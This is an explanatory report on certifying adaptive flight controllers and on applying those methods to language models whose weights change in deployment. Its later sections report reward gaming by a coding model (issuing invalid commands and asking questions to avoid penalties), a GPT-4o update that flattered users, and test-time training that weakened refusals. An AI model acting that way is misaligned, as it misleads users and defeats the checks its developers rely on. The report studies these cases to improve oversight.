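Jacklin reported in August 2008, and Nguyen in 2018, that the FAA had approved no adaptive flight controller beyond gain scheduling. That still appears to be true in October 2026. The regulators' published positions show no sign of a civil approval, and they either treat learning in operation as a research topic or leave it out. Even frozen networks are hard to certify. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a research project that ran from 2021 to 2024, describes continuing uncertainty about how to certify machine learning in aircraft with confidence.

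### The FAA's line between learned and learning AI

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, signed in July 2024, divides AI into two classes. One class, "learned AI," is trained beforehand and stays the same in operation, and the approval covers that version. The developer may use data collected in service to train a better version, but the new version must go through safety assurance before it flies.

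The FAA uses the term "learning AI" for systems that keep changing in operation. Because "it is not possible to qualify each version", the FAA concludes that assurance has to address the learning process itself. It avoided the more common words "offline" and "online" because readers might think they refer to an internet connection.

The F-15 network and the Citation's reinforcement learning controller clearly belong in the second class. The SLS multiplier is harder to classify. The FAA defines AI as a machine-based system that makes estimates, predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people. This definition has no minimum size or complexity and is broad enough to include a single adjustable gain, and arguably an ordinary autopilot.

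In 2024, the FAA wrote of the second class: "Safety assurance methods for learning AI is a lower priority." It expected such systems to remain at the "discovery" stage for more than three years, until at least mid-2027. For highly critical learned systems, it thought regulators might agree on methods in three to five years. The FAA was postponing learning systems rather than banning them, and it mentioned that they may need new regulations, with active performance monitoring or recurrent certification.

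The roadmap lists runtime assurance as a research topic, and only for learned AI. The FAA asks how anyone would know the monitor's model is right and how confident they can be in the backup. It also asks why a backup that can guarantee safe performance isn't the primary controller. The Simplex answer, for a healthy aircraft, is that the backup performs less well. An applicant would still have to show that the primary controller's extra performance is worth the added complexity.

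*Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) calls the FAA's approach "applications-first", meaning that the FAA agrees on evidence with individual applicants and expects to generalize later. The paper's example is a Collins Aerospace function that recommends a cruising altitude. A small neural network replaces a slower conventional calculation, and the pilot decides whether to follow the advice. The function is at Level D, the lowest level with any objectives. Collins described the network, its intended operating conditions, its training data and its test results, and the FAA accepted this kind of evidence in a project-specific document called an issue paper.

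All of that evidence concerns one fixed set of weights. If the network kept learning, some of its training data would come from flights that had not happened yet, so Collins could not have submitted that data.

The FAA planned to use such experience to write position papers in early 2026 on particular uses of machine learning. On 28 September 2026, its page *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* listed no drafts on any subject, but the agency may already have finished some of the papers.

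### EASA's two barriers

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) started with general guidance instead of individual projects. It sorts applications into three levels: AI that assists a person (Level 1), AI that works in a team with a person (Level 2) and advanced automation (Level 3). The second issue of EASA's concept paper covers Levels 1 and 2.

According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA will at first accept only machine learning components that "do not include IDAL A or B" items and that developers trained by offline supervised learning. IDAL stands for item development assurance level, and A and B are the two most demanding levels. An adaptive controller for an airliner's main control surfaces would fail both conditions because it is too critical and learns in flight, so relaxing only one of them would not make it acceptable.

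The guidance focuses on what Bezzecchi and colleagues call a "static, configuration-controlled inference model", which is trained on the ground. The developer has to document the data and training run behind every version, and analyze the effect of moving an approved model to different hardware. The F-15 network updated its weights 80 times a second, so an hour of continuous learning would produce 288,000 versions. A computer could record them all, but nobody could test each one before it was used in flight.

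EASA published its first formal rule proposal on AI, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, in November 2025. The comment period was three months, according to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025). Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the proposal applies to Levels 1 and 2 and to supervised and unsupervised machine learning, with reinforcement learning and generative AI to follow. The website 120magl summarizes the scope clause, DS.AI.010, as excluding online learning systems and any system whose failure could be catastrophic. If that summary is accurate, both barriers have moved from guidance into the proposed rules. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to adapt the framework to particular fields such as airworthiness and air traffic management.

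In June 2026 EASA (2026) released a draft third issue of the concept paper for comment until 12 August. It adds Level 3 and reinforcement learning. The draft may still not provide for the Citation controller, because reinforcement learning is a way of training and does not have to continue in operation. The satellite controller described earlier learned by reinforcement on the ground and flew as a frozen model. EASA does not mention online learning in its announcement.

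The industry's own standard also focuses on frozen networks. Committees of SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE are jointly writing this process standard (ARP6983 at SAE, ED-324 at EUROCAE). The FAA lists it as a standard for learned AI and in 2024 gave its date as "TBD". *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026) still describes it as in development. Once published, it would give makers of frozen networks a common procedure, but it would not by itself help makers of controllers that learn in flight.

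### Medical devices that change by plan

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) faced a similar problem with software that reads scans or monitors patients. Manufacturers wanted to retrain the software as data came in, but a significant change to an approved device normally needs a new submission. In December 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes described in the plan without a new submission. The FDA issued its final guidance on such plans for AI devices in December 2024.

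A plan has three parts:

- A description of the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make.
- A protocol for each change, which covers the data, the retraining, the tests with their pass marks, and the way the update reaches users.
- An assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together.

Suppose a program detects strokes in brain scans. Its plan might allow retraining on images from new scanners if each new version finds at least 92 percent of the strokes in a reserved set of test scans and correctly clears at least 88 percent of the healthy patients. The manufacturer could not release a version that found 94 percent of the strokes but cleared only 85 percent of the healthy patients. It also could not use the plan to add tumor detection, because the device has to keep its intended use.

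The FDA reviews the plan, and the manufacturer checks each update against it. The guidance allows for automatic updates and for versions that differ between hospitals. Continuous learning without human review could therefore qualify in principle, but only if each update had to pass an automatic test before use. An adaptive flight controller uses a new gain at the next time step, so even a one-minute test would make the adaptation too late to be useful.

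A test also protects less well when updates are frequent. If each harmful update has a 5 percent chance of passing, and the results are independent, then the chance that at least one of 20 harmful updates passes is 64 percent. A manufacturer that updates once a year can accept a 5 percent error rate, but one that updates every night needs a much stricter test and a steady supply of new test data.

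### The AI Act on systems that continue to learn

The EU's AI Act mentions continued learning. Its strictest general duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include AI used in hiring and credit scoring, as well as AI safety components in products such as medical devices. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the law's requirements. A substantial modification requires a new assessment.

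Article 43 makes an exception for high-risk systems that continue to learn. Changes to the system and its performance do not count as a substantial modification if the provider determined them at the time of the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. That documentation must also explain how the system will keep meeting the requirements as it changes.

Article 15 requires providers to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs. For example, a program that ranks job applicants and learns from hiring decisions will mostly get results for people it ranked highly, because employers interview few of the others. Adaptive controllers have a similar problem when a gain is much too strong, because it leaves them almost nothing to learn from.

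For most of the listed uses, including hiring, the provider carries out the assessment itself. Some biometric systems and many regulated products need an independent body to do it. The Act doesn't require an outside check of each planned update in either case. Continuous learning without human review could qualify more easily than under the American plan, because Article 43 sets no fixed test for every change. But the Act doesn't settle how precisely a provider must determine a change in advance. A provider can't list future weights, but it could specify the learning rule, limits on the weights and a minimum level of performance. Regulators may not accept that as a description of the change.

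These provisions do not yet apply to high-risk systems. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Only part of this regime carries over to aviation. The Act leaves aircraft to aviation law but requires new aviation rules to take account of its Chapter III, Section 2, and EASA wrote the 2025 proposal in response to that section. Section 2 includes Article 15, so new aviation rules must take account of the warning about feedback loops. They don't have to take account of the exception for planned learning, because Article 43 is in Section 5.

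### Should learning in flight stay excluded?

Without learning on board, a manufacturer can still update a controller by collecting data in service, retraining on the ground and submitting a new frozen version. This is fast enough for slow changes such as wear or new routes. Learning on board is necessary only when the aircraft changes and the controller has to respond during the same flight, as after damage. The flight evidence for such cases, from the F-15 and the Citation, is mixed.

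Frozen software also keeps a fleet uniform. If investigators find a fault in one airliner, the regulator can order the same correction for every aircraft with that software. If each aircraft had learned from its own flights, engineers would have to examine them one by one. Resetting the weights before every takeoff would prevent the differences from accumulating, but would also erase what the controller had learned. Learning also raises a question of responsibility, because the FAA holds designers accountable for how their systems behave, and it classes an algorithm as learning AI when it is no longer under the designer's direct control.

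The best argument for allowing some learning is that certified autopilots already contain numbers that change in flight. The integrator in an ordinary controller accumulates error for as long as the autopilot is on, and no official reviews its value. Engineers can accept this because the integrator's value is added to the command, so it doesn't change the loop's stability margin as long as the command is within its limits. A learned gain, however, multiplies a measured signal, so changing it changes the margin.

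That difference justifies more analysis of learned gains, but not excluding all of them. When a controller has a single bounded gain, its possible versions form one continuous range, and engineers can analyze the whole range at once. NASA did this for SLS, including the case where the gain keeps changing. The FAA's statement that nobody can qualify each version therefore fits large networks well but is too strong for the simplest adaptive controllers.

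The bounds would have to be tighter than NASA's, which left the example rocket no margin against too much gain at the highest multiplier. Keeping a 3-decibel margin would cap the multiplier at 1.41 instead of 2. A control surface that had lost half its effect would then return to only 71 percent of its original effect.

This approach probably would not work for a network with 23 weights, because limits tight enough to make every combination safe would leave the network too weak to help after serious damage to the aircraft. It would need a runtime monitor and a backup controller, an arrangement ASTM F3269 already describes. The backup would have to be able to fly the damaged aircraft.

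Neither the FAA's two classes nor EASA's limits distinguish a controller that learns only a bounded multiplier from a network that can learn almost anything. Until they do, a company with the first kind might do better to present it as a conventional control law with a variable gain and certify it under DO-178C for every value the gain can take.

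## Applying these methods to AI models that learn in deployment

A large language model is a neural network, usually with billions of weights, that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). The weights of most of these models are frozen. When a chatbot recalls last week's conversation, the software has normally put notes about it into the model's input without changing the weights. Several newer methods do change the weights while the model is in use. The FAA's objection to "learning AI", that nobody can qualify each version, applies to only some of these methods.

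### Four ways the weights can change

Test-time training updates a model while it reads. A survey, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), counts 87 papers in this fast-growing line of work. In the version that Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, describe, the model works through a long document in batches of about a thousand tokens:

1. The model predicts each token from the ones before it.
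2. The computer scores each prediction with a loss, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.25 gives a loss of 1.39, and 0.5 gives 0.69.
3. The computer moves the weights *W* a small step in the direction that reduces the average loss ℓ fastest: *W*ₙₑw = *W*ₒₗd − η∇ℓ, where η is the learning rate.
4. The model reads the next batch with the new weights.

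This is the same principle as the MIT rule of the 1950s, which engineers replaced with adaptation laws that had stability proofs. Tandon and colleagues offer no such proof. Instead, before release, they run the whole procedure on many documents and choose starting weights that work well after the updates. They also found that updating after every token can, by chance, make the weights grow uncontrollably, so they average each update over a thousand tokens.

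The method is meant to increase speed. The largest model, with 3 billion parameters, processed 128,000 tokens 2.7 times faster than a standard model that looks back at every earlier token, and it predicted the text slightly better. But its weights hold only a compressed version of the document. At that length, it found a hidden passkey in 6 percent of trials, compared with 99 percent for the standard model.

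A learned memory module confines changes during deployment to a separate part of the network. In *Titans* (2025), the module's weights change most when the input is surprising, as measured by the gradient of a loss. The paper reports success with inputs of more than 2 million tokens. *Titans Revisited* (2025) describes the results as difficult to reproduce because the original paper came without code and didn't specify several design choices. *ATLAS* (2025), a later memory design, avoids the word "training" for such methods because what they learn is typically lost when the memory resets.

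Self-generated fine-tuning is meant to make lasting changes to a model's weights. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), a model reads a passage and writes its own training material about it, called a self-edit. The model trains on the self-edit, then answers questions about the passage without the passage in view. Accuracy rose from 33.5 to 47.0 percent after reinforcement learning improved the self-edits. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) shows how much trial and error finding good self-edits takes. Each round produced 750 self-edits for 50 passages. Each self-edit was used to train a clone of the model and earned a reward only if the clone's accuracy improved.

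The fourth method is periodic retraining on data from users. Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its Tab model on whether programmers accept or reject its suggestions. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that Tab handles over 400 million requests a day. Cursor also retrains Composer, its larger coding model, on user data. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, says the company collects billions of tokens of user interactions, turns them into rewards, adjusts all the weights, tests the result and releases it, as often as every five hours. Daily Dose of Data Science dates that account to March 2026.

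Only periodic retraining has a well-documented commercial record, and the other three methods still appear to be research. Periodic retraining is also the least like an adaptive controller. Each Composer user works with a frozen checkpoint (a saved set of weights) that has passed a test, so in the FAA's terms this is learned AI with a very short release cycle. At one new version every five hours, Composer would go through about 1,750 versions a year, as many as the F-15 network would have gone through in 22 seconds.

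### The parts of an adaptive controller and their counterparts

| In flight control | Closest counterpart in a language model | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | The text the model is reading, or the model as it was before the update | In use, but neither describes a good answer |
| Error signal | Prediction loss, or users' reactions | Prediction loss in research, users' reactions in products |
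| Adapted parameters (7 in the F-15's pitch axis) | 88 million in one test-time design, all of them in periodic retraining | Tested |
| Bounds on weights | An allowed interval around each weight | Tested on models of up to 27 billion parameters, with behavior certified only for much smaller parts |
| Dead zone | A threshold that errors must reach before anything changes | Designed for prompts, not weights |
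| Stop-learning signal | Updates that shrink near a limit, or a gate that rejects them | Tested in research |
| Monitor | Tests before release and usage statistics afterward | In use, with one well-known miss |
| Backup controller | The previous frozen version | In use, unverified |
| Reversion | Restoring the earlier weights | Exact, but took about a day in one product |

### What counts as an error

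In test-time training, the next token plays the role of the aircraft's reference model. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) points out that every prompt already contains this training signal, since each token shows whether the model predicted it correctly. The signal is plentiful and exact, but it rewards the model for matching the document, whatever the document contains.

A falling training loss doesn't guarantee that the model has learned something useful. Liu, Lu and colleagues taught a model eight programming libraries, one at a time (*In-Cell Learning*, 2026). Its accuracy rose by 10.7 points on each library it had known poorly, but by only 2.7 points on the one it already knew best, even though the training loss fell normally there too.

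User reactions come closer to what the designers want. Jackson and colleagues report that in live comparisons, Composer's edits survived in users' code 2.28 percent more often after this training, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 percent. But the reward had loopholes. The company originally discarded examples in which the model issued an invalid command, so Composer learned to issue one on tasks it was likely to fail. The F-15's dead zone similarly hid a pilot's roll errors from the network. In both cases the designers meant to filter out useless data but removed evidence of failure.

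Later, Composer began asking clarifying questions to put off risky edits, because the reward never penalized Composer for code it had not written. The editing rate would have kept falling if the company had not noticed the trend and changed the reward.

### Bounding the weights

Tandon and colleagues adapt 88 million weights in a model with 760 million parameters. If each weight could take only two values, the F-15's seven-weight pitch network would have 128 possible settings, while the number of settings for the language model would have about 26 million digits. That is too many to test, so researchers have tried to limit the values the weights can take.

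Liu and colleagues take their limits from the way developers compress models. A 4-bit model stores each weight as one of 16 levels multiplied by a shared scale. Suppose the levels are 0.1 apart. Any value between 0.25 and 0.35 then rounds to 0.3, and the compression throws the difference away. In-cell learning uses that spare room. It sets each weight to

*w* = *ŵ* + *M* tanh(*z*),

where *ŵ* is the released value, *M* is slightly less than the distance to the edge of the interval and *z* is the quantity that training adjusts. Since tanh always lies between −1 and 1, no amount of training can push the weight out of its interval. Rounding the weights gives back the released file, and subtracting the update restores the original model exactly.

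The formula also slows learning as a weight approaches its limit. When a weight is 90 percent of the way there, the slope of tanh is 0.19, so further training moves the weight at about a fifth of the normal rate. The F-15's floating limiter needed a separate stop-learning signal to do this.

The largest test covered about 24 billion weights in a 27-billion-parameter model, and all of them rounded back correctly. In two longer runs, one weight in 1.4 billion failed to do so at the sixth update. On published models, the method stored 83 to 99 percent of a set of real facts. Learning weakened over six tasks in an 8-billion-parameter model, with the score on each newly taught task falling from 0.761 to 0.376. Retention of earlier tasks depended on replaying their material. In one experiment, replay raised the first task's retention after five later updates from 19.3 to 84.8 percent, much as stored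 flight data can make up for a lack of excitation.

None of this bounds what the model does. Liu and colleagues took an update whose training had already gone wrong and forced every weight back inside its interval. The model's perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens it is choosing among, was still 2.1 million, compared with about 11 to 29 for a working model. The intervals come from a file format, whereas engineers knew the rocket's gain margin at each limit of the SLS multiplier. Liu and colleagues therefore claim only that the tested version can always be recovered, not that tests of the released model remain valid after an update.

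### Certifying a region of weights

Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, start from behavior and work back to the weights:

1. The developer chooses a measurable requirement, such as at least 90 percent accuracy on the original task.
2. An algorithm looks for the largest box around the current weights, with one interval for each weight, in which every possible setting meets the requirement.
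3. After any later update, the computer moves each weight that has left its interval back to the nearest edge.

The third step is the projection that adaptive controllers use. The guarantee holds whatever data or training method produced the update, so nobody has to retest the new version for that requirement. This resembles a Simplex argument, except that the protected region contains weights instead of plant states.

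Checking a whole box of weights requires interval arithmetic. If a weight lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and its input is 1, the output lies between 0.9 and 1.1. The computer carries such ranges through the network to bound the worst possible result, which takes at most four times as much computation as running the network once. However, interval arithmetic does not track which quantities are linked. If a later layer subtracts that output from itself, the true answer is always 0, but interval arithmetic gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2. These errors accumulate from layer to layer, like the wrapping effect in reachability analysis, so the early layers of a deep network have almost no freedom to change.

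The experiments are correspondingly small. One used a network with two convolutional layers of eight channels each, which learned handwritten digits two at a time. Another used photographs and an 18-layer network, but only the last layer kept learning after the first task. In the language experiments, the researchers kept commercial text models frozen and certified a single linear layer on top, which classified posts as hateful or not, or reviews by sentiment. The guarantees were useful at that scale, often with little loss of accuracy on new data. None of the experiments certified changes inside a language model that writes text.

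Safety requirements also left little room to learn in one of the digit tests. With the basic method, accuracy on the second pair of digits averaged 20 percent. Freezing the 5 percent of weights that mattered most to the first pair raised it to 39 percent. The best result, 73 percent, required sample data from the second pair in advance, which an engineer preparing for unforeseen damage would not have.

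The certificate rests on a finite set of test examples, so it needs an allowance for luck. With *N* independent examples and a chance β of being wrong, the allowance on an error rate is

√(ln(1/β) / 2*N*).

For 10,000 examples and β = 0.05, the allowance is 1.2 percentage points, which is small enough for a hate-speech filter. The formula is impractical for rare harms, because an allowance of one in a million would require about 1.5 trillion examples. Even a sharper formula for tests with no failures would require about three million. Both formulas assume that people will use the model on the same mix of inputs as in the test.

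### Testing each update before accepting it

A gate tests each update instead of requiring a proof. *STABLE* (Hoy and Celik, 2025) introduces one for self-edits to Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about 7 billion parameters. The edits use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a large weight matrix and adds the product of two thin matrices to it. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-16 adapter has about 131,000 adjustable numbers instead of 16.8 million.

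The gate measures how much the edit makes the model forget. If the score exceeds a set limit, the gate searches for the largest fraction of the edit that stays within it, and rejects the edit if even a small fraction exceeds it. Hoy and Celik compared three limits: a 7 percent drop in accuracy on earlier questions, a loss of confidence of 0.08 bits per token, and a drift of 0.7 bits per token from the base model's predictions. Over sequences of eight edits, the accuracy gate gave the best cumulative gain, 0.397. The three gates allowed similar amounts of drift, so distance from the original model was a poor guide to how well the updated model would answer. The published figures come from the better of two evaluations for each gate, and the only task was factual question answering.

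If a gate compares each version only with the one before, eight permitted losses of 7 points could add up to 56 points. Comparing every version with the original avoids this, but eventually blocks useful learning too.

*PID-Gated Continual Prompt Adaptation Under Noisy Feedback* (2026) borrows directly from control engineering. One of its gates acts like a dead zone, allowing a change only after recent errors have accumulated past a threshold. Another saves a snapshot before the change and restores it if the average error is higher afterward. However, the method edits the model's written instructions rather than its weights.

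Whether a gate is worth having depends on what it lets through. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026), which concerns stored skills and not weights, gives the condition

π*αG* > (1 − π)*βL*.

Here π is the share of proposed updates that are beneficial, α and β are the shares of beneficial and harmful updates that the gate accepts, and *G* and *L* are the average gain and loss. Suppose half the proposals are beneficial, each gains 1 point, and the gate accepts 90 percent of the beneficial updates and 10 percent of the harmful ones. If a harmful update lowers the score by 5 points, the system gains an average of 0.45 points per proposal and loses 0.25, so it improves overall. If a harmful update lowers the score by 10 points, the average loss rises to 0.50 and the system gets worse. As with the paired detectors on a self-driving car, a second test adds nothing if it misses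 the same harmful updates as the first.

### An update that passed its tests

In April 2025, two tests missed the same fault in an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other changes. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. Each of the changes had looked beneficial on its own, but together they seem to have weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

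OpenAI's offline evaluations of the update looked good, and users in a small trial liked the model. Neither test measured sycophancy, the tendency to please the user at the expense of honesty. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because the evaluation and trial results were positive.

The release was complete on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night as a stopgap. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. For roughly four days, the monitor consisted of staff reading feedback and usage data, whereas the F-15's floating limiter allowed an erroneous pitch command to last only a tenth of a second. The comparison is a little unfair, because a bad pitch command can break up an aircraft in flight, and a chatbot's flattery is a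 less immediate danger.

The backup was the previous GPT-4o. It was less sycophantic, but no one had proved it safe, and it had gone through the same review process, which had no test for sycophancy. A frozen language model has no proven recovery region, and if it takes over in the middle of a conversation, it has to continue from whatever the faulty version has already written.

Tandon and colleagues add a static layer beside each changing one, which they call "safe" storage. This layer protects knowledge from being overwritten, but it cannot take over from the rest of the model.

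Restoring weights is the only item on which language models have a clear advantage. A computer can reload an earlier file bit for bit, and test-time training starts each document from the same weights. But restoring the weights does not undo what the model did in the meantime. Users have already followed its advice, agents have sent emails, and programmers have merged its code. Some of that output may also end up in the training data for the next version.

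### Where the comparison breaks down

An adaptive controller's tracking error has a physical meaning, and a large error usually indicates a problem. Prediction loss has no such connection to whether a model is behaving well. If a model adapts to a leaflet of false medical advice, its loss falls because it gets better at predicting false medical advice. The update can also damage behavior unrelated to the document. Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails*, found that weight updates on users' own prompts weakened refusals of harmful requests in several smaller models, but hardly affected two larger ones.

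There is also no sensor that can measure when text becomes harmful. The F-15's engineers could set a limit on structural loads and check it in simulation. "Take another tablet" may be good advice for one patient and dangerous for another, depending on facts the text does not contain. A monitor can classify text, but the classifier is usually another learned model that makes its own errors. Zheng and colleagues therefore advise against treating a foundation model as the trusted core of a vehicle or robot. They want formal proof for the simpler parts around it, because the size of these models and the difficulty of specifying correct behavior are severe obstacles to verifying them directly.

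Unlike gusts, which do not respond to an aircraft's adaptation law, users may choose their inputs in order to change the model. Most do not intend to change it, but their reactions still shape it, as the GPT-4o ratings did. This weakens any certificate that assumes future inputs will resemble the test set. Users also affect excitation, because a person who spends a month asking about tax law supplies plenty of data on tax law and almost none on whether the model can still answer a medical question.

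While a model reads a document, its updates cannot change the rest of the text, so it lacks the feedback that usually causes instability in a control loop. That feedback arises when the model writes. In the design by Tandon and colleagues, the model trains on its own tokens after producing a full batch of them, then continues with the changed weights, so an early mistake becomes part of its training data. Periodic retraining creates a slower loop, in which the model influences its users and is later trained on data from them.

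### The case for narrow, slow learning

Most of these difficulties arise with an open-ended assistant that learns without supervision, which engineers do not have to build. They can freeze the large model and update only a small adapter, on a task where software can check the answers. They can also deploy each update only after it passes a test.

An update to a coding assistant can wait for review, unlike one to a damaged aircraft's controller, because the assistant can use yesterday's weights for another day with little harm. Five hours is enough to run a substantial set of tests, and a company that wanted more assurance could take a week. The fallback is also available whenever an update fails, which is not true on a badly damaged airplane.

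On a narrow task, an AI model's outputs can still be checked against something like a reference model. Grosvenor and colleagues describe a system for engineering and space operations in which learned models propose actions, fixed rules check them against hard limits, and validated physics software makes the final decision. On 100 aircraft shapes new to the system, the share of airflow simulations that reached a stable solution rose from under 1 percent to 74 percent. The company that built the system reported these figures, and the test did not involve learning in deployment. But the physics check doesn't depend on the learned models' weights, so it would apply equally to models that kept changing.

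The argument works best for a classifier or a component with a reliable external check, where the certified linear layers already offer a modest proof. It works less well for Composer. Compilers and test suites catch many faults in code, but the reward loopholes still appeared, even though code is comparatively easy to measure and the model had a gate. For a general assistant, slow updates give people time to look for harm, but people would still need to work out what to measure.

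A slow gate doesn't help with test-time training either. A model that updates every thousand tokens changes its weights about 128 times in a 128,000-token document, and testing every version would cancel the gain in speed. Starting each document from the same weights at least prevents changes from building up across users. A developer could also let the model adapt to thousands of varied documents and run the safety tests after each one. This would sample the learning process, as the F-15 team did with its repeated hardovers, but it wouldn't show how the model behaves after adapting to a document that nobody thought to include.
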